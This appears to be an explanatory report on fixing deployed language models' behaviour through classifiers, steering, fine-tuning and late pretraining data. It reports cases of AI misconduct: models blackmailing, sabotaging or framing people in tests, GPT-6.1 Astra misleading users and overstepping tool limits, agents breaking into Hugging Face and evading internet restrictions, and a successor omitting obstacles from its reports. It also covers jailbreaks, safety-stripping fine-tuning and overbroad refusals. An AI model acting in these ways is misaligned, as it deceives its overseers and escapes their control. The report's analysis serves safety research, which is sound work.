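GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole drop in sycophancy. But the comparison used the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. The rollback had reversed the effects of one update, and a good deal of ordinary sycophancy remained for training to remove. OpenAI concluded that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does.

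### Classifiers

For requests about weapons, developers want a stronger safeguard than an instruction. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on one such safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These filters sort text into harmful and harmless, and are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. To build them, Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of rules about what content to allow (recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas). Claude then generates many prompts and answers of both kinds, in different languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier read the user's message and another read the answer as the model wrote it.

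In a test reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7 per cent. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless queries and used too much compute to be practical.

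Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the cost down by screening in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which reuses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for every token anyway. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of learned weights and b a constant. During training the researchers averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

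When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the message and the answer together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can set the threshold low.

The team tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe forwarded only about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for further screening, which accounts for most of the saving. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen everything for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running the model. Screening 5.5 per cent of exchanges in the same way would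 add 1.4 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1 per cent for the new system on Claude Opus 4 traffic, a tenth of the figure used for a filter in the earlier break-even calculation.

The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for four designs, with compute relative to the first.

| Design | Relative compute | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
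|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic reports that the newest design cut the refusal rate by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the older design's rate in the table is 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the newest one. The newest design's clear gain is in compute. Testers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found about two at the intermediate designs' rate, so chance could easily explain the difference.

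Low refusal rates also depend on how much the developer chooses to block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. The company had said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions would trigger such a switch, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 per cent in independent tests with the safeguards on. But on Agents' Last Exam, the model passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0 per cent overall, including those the safeguards diverted. Biologists can therefore lose most of the model's benefit even when the average effect across all traffic looks small.

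Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. After the release, staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. This cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, although requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges users for a request that the biology classifier stops, even if the answer has not begun, and charges separately for the replacement model's answer.

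A classifier can also trigger a milder intervention than a refusal. If it detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt for that conversation.

### Steering the activations

A developer can also change the activations while the model is writing. Persona vectors are one way to do so for character traits such as sycophancy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out the procedure. The developer describes the trait in ordinary language, and an automated process collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that do not. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, v. The developer finds the layer where adding it changes behaviour most and, as the model writes, replaces that layer's activations h with

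h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Applying it to a layer with 4,096 activations takes about 4,000 additions per token, compared with the 14 billion operations a 7-billion-parameter model uses to produce the token.

The main drawback is a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that steering against a trait at deployment suppressed it but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, especially when they steered strongly. They also tried adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, on data that would otherwise have taught the model that trait, and removing the vector afterwards. This limited the trait and lowered MMLU scores much less.

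If a steering vector supplies the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, training does not need to shift the weights towards that trait, and the finished model runs without steering. Steering at deployment alters every answer, including those in which the trait would never have appeared, which probably explains some of the lost ability. Steering during fine-tuning is less damaging, but the developer has to choose it beforehand, so it cannot help a model already in service unless the developer trains it again. Some ways of changing how a model picks its tokens need even earlier preparation. SafeBeam, for example, relies on tags that the developer inserts in the pretraining text.

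### Restricting access

Limiting who can use a model, or what the model can access, takes almost no compute per query. A company could let an email agent draft messages but require an employee to send them, though this takes up the employee's time. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a version of the company's models with looser biology safeguards, so the broad classifier doesn't have to apply to everyone.

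Such schemes depend on knowing who the users are. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, which obliged Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

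Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI systems, but users could not see this restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered, but less well than it could have. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers and developers protested, the company agreed to show users when the safeguard was active, according to IlSoftware.it. Even a restriction this rare can damage trust in all the model's answers if it is hidden, because users cannot tell which ones it has weakened.

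### What remains in the weights

None of these changes alters what the model would do without them. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifiers were added to the same model that had complied with 86 per cent of the jailbreak prompts without them. A filter might stop an email agent from sending a blackmail threat, but the agent would be just as likely to write another. Going back to an earlier version changes the weights in use, but the earlier model still has whatever dispositions it had before.

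A developer cannot enforce changes made at deployment once it has released a model's weights. Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 can choose the system prompt and whether to run a filter, and the developer cannot restrict access to those copies or replace them with an earlier version. The same would be true if the weights were stolen. A developer that plans to release the weights, or expects them to be stolen, has to train the desired behaviour into them.

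Prompts and filters also tend to cover only what someone foresaw. A classifier trained on rules about chemical weapons has not learned to flag blackmail. A general instruction to be honest covers more situations but has a weaker effect. Widening a classifier to catch unforeseen dangers leads to refusals like those Fable 5's biology users met.

The usual reply is that developers can correct such gaps within hours and test the correction on real traffic. OpenAI's new prompt supports the claim about speed, since no change to the weights could have been ready that Sunday night. Classifiers can take longer, and the work on Fable 5's biology rules took weeks. The shadow deployment of December 2025 used real traffic to measure refusals before any user encountered one.

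Testing on real traffic is less helpful when the developer measures the wrong thing. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' reactions. The trial therefore counted sycophancy in the model's favour when it should have detected it as a fault.

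Monitoring after release can catch some problems that tests miss. Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude write a short safety assessment, hidden from users, after its answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 these assessments find 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The assessments only mark conversations for later review. If they were used to block conversations, that false-positive rate would mean twenty times as many refusals as the newest constitutional classifiers produce. When reviewers find a problem, Anthropic's safeguards staff can adjust the deployed model's system prompt or work with the fine-tuning teams to change the rewards used in training.

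## Changes made by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

When prompts and filters are not enough, a developer can train the finished model a little further, or change the post-training data and rerun part of that stage. This can take very little data. In one Anthropic experiment, training on 3 million tokens of conversation stopped nearly all the blackmail and sabotage in the company's tests. Tice and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning set was more than a thousand times as large.

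### The methods, and what one attempt takes

Kutasov and colleagues used between 3 million and 85 million tokens for supervised fine-tuning aimed at a single kind of behaviour. At the speed of Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on one chip would take seven minutes for 3 million tokens and about three hours for 85 million. Claude models are presumably larger, but writing the data and testing the result probably still take longer than the training.

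A common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × (g − b))

Here g is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer in a pair, b is the same quantity for the worse answer, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as g − b grows, which can happen because b falls, even if g never rises. In a 2026 study of the company's Gemini 3 Flash model, Google DeepMind researchers found that DPO made the worse answers extremely improbable without making the better ones more likely. They switched to a version that limits this effect. It sometimes did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning but was harder to keep stable, and they concluded that it was not worth the trouble.

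*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method of the same name for teaching a model to reason from a written policy. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and has a model reason about requests and answer them. A second model discards the poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge that can read the policy scores the model's answers.

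Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, so it suits long agentic work where good examples are hard to write. But it is much slower than supervised fine-tuning, and the run described earlier took ten days. Kutasov and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods and got similar effects, so a developer can use supervised fine-tuning to look for a good dataset and keep reinforcement learning for the final version.

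### Teaching the reasons

To correct the email agent's behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests that gave it a reason to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

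For the next version, the researchers generated the answers with a system prompt that told the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training. The resulting answers avoided misbehaving and also discussed why it would be wrong. Training on them cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

The third dataset replaced the test situation with conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect at a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps on its own, and asks what caused an earlier automated blackout.

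| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best test-like data, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than either model trained on test-like scenarios. The audit result is the stronger one because a developer can't write training scenarios for every situation an agent will meet.

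In the last step of making the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training, so the topic of the conversations did little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action. But rewriting changes an answer in many ways at once, and they did not test rewritten answers with the explanations removed. The experiment shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, and makes it plausible that the reasons are the important part.

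When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their alignment post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, so more of the same training would not have been enough. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to chat tasks containing harmful requests. Scores on the misbehaviour tests then improved faster. The gain was small, but it supports their view that the original data covered too narrow a range of situations.

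Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original blackmail tests. A zero on known tests is only weak evidence of how a model will do on new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

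### The Gemini 3 Flash experiments

Google DeepMind's study is a useful check on Anthropic's results because it applies similar methods to another company's model. The team started with a short list of traits they wanted Gemini to have. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated a situation where the trait would matter and wrote a user message based on it. A review step checked that the message was realistic and would bring out the trait. Pro then answered the message with the trait described in its system prompt, and a fresh copy of Pro refined the answer. Another model filtered out weak examples, and the team removed near-duplicates and the system prompts.

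Before training on the conversations, the team trained the model on synthetic documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, written as if Gemini already had the traits. This step followed a method called model spec midtraining.

The conversations were all requests for advice with a single answer, so the team chose four tests that differed from them. In the first, Gemini acts as a therapist while another model plays a client and presses Gemini to endorse increasingly delusional beliefs. The second gives Gemini tools and a performance target it can reach only by breaking a rule. The third is the email-agent test. In the fourth, an auditing model picks one of the traits and spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate it, adjusting its tactics to Gemini's replies.

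Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describe as mild to significant. Training on the documents improved most of the results, and often added to the gains from the conversations. General ability, measured by comparisons of chat answers and by programming tasks, hardly changed. The team borrowed much of their method from Kutasov and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent, but together they show that advice-style data can change the behaviour of agents in more than one model family.

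The document training took much longer to get right. The team spent many weeks of staff time without a positive result, and the training often severely damaged the model's general ability. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked for important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The training that eventually worked used documents that were planned around a particular trait, how it would show and why, then heavily rewritten. It also used a fuller description of the traits, which explained how to trade them off and when not to apply them. The team did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered.

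To teach Gemini to act on its own initiative only when appropriate, the team wrote example conversations in which it asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If nearly every training prompt calls for a behaviour, the model can predict the answers well by always producing it, and it can't learn from the data when not to.

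A reviewer reading one example at a time will miss this kind of fault, so the team had a model read large batches and list recurring patterns. They then merged the lists and counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample. Two patterns turned up in more than a fifth of the data: opening with emotional reassurance and opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise. The team removed the examples with each pattern in turn and retrained. Verdict openings fell from 52 to 41 per cent of answers, and reassuring openings fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

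The researchers had suspected that the reassurance in some synthetic training examples made Gemini more willing to endorse delusions. But Gemini scored about the same on the delusion test with and without those examples, and much better in both cases than with no synthetic data. A model can therefore pick up habits that the safety tests do not detect, and checking the data before training takes less work than finding those habits afterwards.

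Both companies found that rewriting answers was the most valuable step. Google DeepMind recommends that teams with little money use their best model only to criticise and rewrite drafts, because its rewrite of even a bad draft can be better than its own first attempt.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer has to train on data that contains an unwanted trait. In the standard example, models fine-tuned on programming answers with hidden security flaws can become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt during training that instructs the model to show the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes the prompt afterwards. Like a persona vector added during fine-tuning, the prompt already produces the trait, so training builds less of it into the weights.

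According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained in this way on insecure code showed no emergent misalignment with an ordinary system prompt or with no system prompt. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. A programming company could plausibly use the last of these in good faith, so a developer who relies on inoculation needs to test the model under many realistic system prompts as well as the default one.

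Kutasov and colleagues used the effect in reverse by training on well-behaved answers placed after a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Because the prompt makes good behaviour less likely, training has to change the weights more to produce it, and misbehaviour in the tests fell further.

### How deep the changes go

Inoculated traits are one example of a general worry that fine-tuning covers up a behaviour without removing it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that, on harmful requests, the two differed mostly in their predictions for the first few tokens of the answer. When the researchers started a base model's answer with a few words of refusal, it usually went on to refuse, much as the chat model did. Chat models often continued a harmful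 answer if the researchers supplied its first few words.

Further fine-tuning can also weaken such safety training, even by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also made models comply with harmful requests more often, though the effect was smaller.

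Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which treats a model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. In their mathematical account, when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training, so by this account what it learned in post-training would be about 130 times as easy to disturb. That figure is only an illustration, because the theory uses a simplified picture of text and treats all tokens alike. In their experiments, models trained towards a behaviour lost it quickly after further training on opposite examples, and larger models and those with more pretraining lost it faster.

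Further training causes Ji and colleagues' models to return to old tendencies, and better later training protects against this. Kutasov and colleagues describe a different kind of reversion. On their account, Claude fell back on pretraining without further training, because it had met a situation that its safety data did not cover. Broader safety data protects against this kind of reversion.

Fine-tuning probably doesn't have to be shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues reduced the weakness they had found by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which suggests that the weakness came largely from the training examples. In ordinary safety data, refusals start at the first word, so a model never learns to stop partway through a harmful answer. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data also changed behaviour over many steps of tool use, which a change to the opening words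 alone would be unlikely to do.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects of earlier training last through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. Three had trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had also trained on better conversation data. All three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout the run. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training also encouraged. A long run that rewards only finished code or solved problems would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

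A more practical answer is replay, which mixes the model's ordinary fine-tuning data into the new training. Google DeepMind's team got much better results this way than when they trained on their synthetic conversations alone at the end. Without the mixture, the model sometimes collapsed into strange behaviour. It also became worse at using tools, since the synthetic conversations included no tool use. In the rule-breaking test, this loss of skill could be mistaken for good conduct, because a model that has forgotten how to call a tool can look as if it is refusing to, and may even invent a reason.

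In that case replay protected general ability from the new behavioural data, but it can also protect behaviour from later data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that adding safety examples to a later fine-tuning set reduced the damage, although it did not fully restore the original safeguards. A developer who controls every later stage can therefore preserve a fine-tuned behaviour by continuing to train on it. Someone who downloads the weights need not do so, and for models with downloadable weights the fragility of fine-tuned behaviour remains a strong argument for making the change earlier.

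### Documents in a finished chat model

A developer can also train a finished chat model on synthetic documents, instead of training the base model on them and then repeating post-training. Documents teach facts better than conversations do. Kutasov and colleagues converted several sets of documents about Claude's constitution into questions and answers with the same content. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than those trained on the questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

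They suggest that pretraining accustoms a model to learning facts from documents, and that conversations mainly teach it how an assistant talks. A model trained on unfamiliar claims in conversations may therefore learn that assistants invent things. In their own experiments, they trained a base model on the documents and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large collection of documents and stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail test.

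Training the finished model costs far less because the developer does not have to repeat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which accounted for almost all of the late option's cost in the earlier example. Many researchers outside the large laboratories can only train the finished model, because they lack the data and software to repeat a commercial model's post-training. They can train an open base model on open conversation datasets, but this will produce a different assistant from the one the developer released.

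A chat model that trains on documents last can lose some of its ability to hold a conversation or use tools, because documents contain no turns of conversation and usually no tool calls, and no later training repairs the damage. Google DeepMind's first attempts started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and the team suspect that this contributed to their weeks of failures. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seemed to help, though they did not isolate its effect. The finished chat model is good enough for a quick experiment on whether a model can absorb a set of facts. If people will use the model, the evidence so far favours training the base model on the documents, then on conversations that teach it to act on what it has read.

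### GPT-6.1 Astra

Repeating reinforcement learning can account for most of the cost of going back to the base model. The developer of a faulty model must therefore choose between paying for that stage again and hoping that a short additional round of training will fix the fault.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model that it had planned to release in October. The new version wrote better, handled complex jobs with less help and was less prone to "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without checking back, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off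 and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

A model that persists longer when a task gets hard may also be less likely to stop and ask permission. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks could produce both tendencies, although OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it shelved the model. The company hoped to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, which suggests that it expected to fix the faults in post-training without pretraining again.

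Even so, large reinforcement learning runs had become hard to start. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company held back some of the larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for them. It restarted the main run on 28 August. In late September it halted training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

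OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The second halt took up part of that time, so the seven weeks are a poor measure of how long the repair took.

The repair also seems to have been incomplete. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores on the other tests less reassuring.

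## How inserting data near the end of pretraining works

When new documents are added at the end of pretraining, only a short part of the training has to be repeated. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding them last also changed the base model most. The size of the effect depends on how the learning rate changes towards the end of training, and with a badly matched schedule the documents can have almost no effect.

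### Why late data can leave a larger mark

Training adjusts the weights once per batch of text, and each batch in a large run holds several million tokens. For Olmo 3 7B, Ettinger and colleagues raised the learning rate to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Other developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it sharply in a final cooldown.

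Lowering the learning rate helps because each batch is only a sample of the text, so each adjustment to the weights is partly noise. Smaller adjustments let the noise average out, so the weights settle instead of continuing to shift. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell to zero. It reached a lower loss (average prediction error) than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

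The learning rate also affects how much of each batch survives in the finished model. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks every weight slightly at each step before adding the new adjustment. The finished weights are therefore a weighted average of all the adjustments, in which step i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the shrinking and T is the last step. Every later step multiplies the contribution by a number below one, so late data keeps more of its effect. But the first factor, ηᵢλ, is proportional to the learning rate, so data read at the very end, when the learning rate is small, hardly moves the weights.

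If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, and its peak value times the weight decay λ times the number of steps is 10, a step's contribution is proportional to u × e^(−5u²), where u is the fraction of the run remaining. The contribution is greatest at u = 0.32, about two-thirds of the way through. A batch read at that point contributes almost six times as much as one read with 80 per cent of the run remaining, and almost four times as much as one read with 5 per cent remaining. In practice the best point comes later, because early updates were computed for weights that have since changed.

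In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured when in training it is best to insert data. They ran each finished model over the batches it was trained on, in the original order, and plotted the loss. The curve is lowest at the batches that the model retained best.

They then tested whether that is also the best place for special data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix richer in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules they trained ten models, each with the code-rich mix in a different tenth of the run. Under every schedule, the model with the lowest loss on held-out code-rich text was the one trained on such text where the curve was lowest. In one schedule the learning rate dropped to 1 per cent of its peak after 70 per cent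 of the run. The code-rich mix worked better before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling after it.

A developer can't train a large model twice to find the right place for the data, so Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula, based on the weights cᵢ, to models with 111 million parameters. The formula's predictions of the curve's shape correlated at about 0.98 with the measured curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

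The formula may also explain a result in Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. Meta annealed its models on the training problems from two maths tests, and the 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly while the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve. Meta suggested that the larger model was not short of data, but Bergsma and colleagues point out that its annealing lasted 40 million tokens at 16 million tokens per batch, or about three steps, with a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero.

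### When to lower the learning rate

If a model needs a high learning rate to learn from late data and a low one afterwards to settle, the new data should arrive before the learning rate falls. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this in more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on a further 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of maths. The runs differed in when the maths was introduced and when the learning rate began to fall.

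In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, loss on maths was lowest when the learning rate was still at its peak as the maths entered and fell only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period that contained maths. For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay took up the last 40 per cent of that period when the maths entered all at once and the last 20 per cent when its share rose gradually from zero. These are about the same number of steps, because the gradual version takes twice as long to use the same amount of maths.

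Two smaller experiments are consistent with this. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs that tested two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last tenth of training. Curated data with a warmup-stable-decay schedule gave the best score, while curated data with a cosine schedule scored slightly worse than the cosine schedule alone. The developers conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem. Its developers resumed training from a late checkpoint, held the learning rate constant and averaged six of the resulting checkpoints, which reduces noise without lowering the learning rate.

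These experiments measured prediction error or benchmark scores. Placing data near the end of pretraining might not affect a disposition such as honesty in the same way as it affects knowledge of maths, although the mechanism applies to any text.

### The procedure

To insert documents late, a developer takes the following steps.

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls.
2. Decide what share of the new training text the documents will make up.
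3. Fill the rest with replay, that is, text like that of the earlier training.
4. Train on the mixture and lower the learning rate towards the end.
5. Repeat post-training.
6. Put a control branch through the same steps. It starts from the same checkpoint and has the same schedule and number of tokens, but reads only ordinary text.

Outsiders often lack a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, estimated how much more data they need as a result. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. One version used a single learning rate schedule with a short cooldown for the whole run. The other finished pretraining, then reset the optimiser and raised the learning rate again. The second version would have needed 6.4 times as much maths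 data to match the first version's loss on maths, and 9.9 times as much code to match its loss on code. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release checkpoints from before the cooldown, together with the running averages that AdamW keeps.

Restarting after the learning rate has reached zero can still work, but the result depends on the new learning rate and where the new data is placed. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished such a run and trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion of maths-rich text. Placing that text halfway through the extra training worked better than placing it at the end at all three learning rates they tried, but at the highest rate the model ended up worse at maths than before the restart. Inserting the same text 97 per cent of the way through the original run worked as well as the best restart, and it required no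 extra tokens or search for a new learning rate.

*KletterMix* (2026) branched five separate runs from the checkpoint at the end of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. The runs differed only in how much of the other text was replaced with German web text. Each run read 12 billion tokens on a single machine with eight B200s. Olmo 3 7B originally trained at 7,700 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, one branch takes about 430 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight chips, so a developer could run four branches and a control in under two weeks.

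If the quantity of inserted documents is fixed, their share of the training data determines how long the run must be. Documents totalling 500 million tokens make up half of a one-billion-token run, but 1 per cent of a 50-billion-token run. A longer run includes more ordinary text, which helps preserve the model's abilities but also competes with each inserted document.

Replay can even help the model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang measured this benefit by how much more target data a model without replay would need to reach the same loss. In midtraining, it would need 1.5 times as much for code, 1.9 times as much for maths and 2.1 times as much for instructions. Replay no longer helped if three-quarters of the target data had appeared earlier in training.

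*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* suggests that this result depends on the learning rate schedule. Mixing maths with web text gave a lower loss on maths than saving all the maths for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the added training. Pure maths at the end did best if the learning rate stayed constant or began to fall only as the maths arrived. Replay spreads a fixed amount of maths over a longer period, so some of it arrives earlier, when a falling learning rate is still fairly high. Kotha and Liang had so little target data that it probably all fell within their cooldown, where moving some of it earlier would help for the same reason. A developer who can choose a better schedule still has reason to use replay, because loss on web text usually rose as the maths became more concentrated.

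### Which domains gain, and when to start

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of midtraining with its alternatives. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with C4, a collection of web text. Partway through, they mixed in code, maths, instructions, general-knowledge questions or better-quality web pages. The control continued on C4 for the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets, with five random seeds for each, and measured the loss on the fine-tuning task and on C4, where a higher loss after fine-tuning indicates forgetting.

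| Midtraining of the 1-billion model | Loss on Python code | Loss on school maths | C4 loss after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only (control) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| 12% maths | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.135 |

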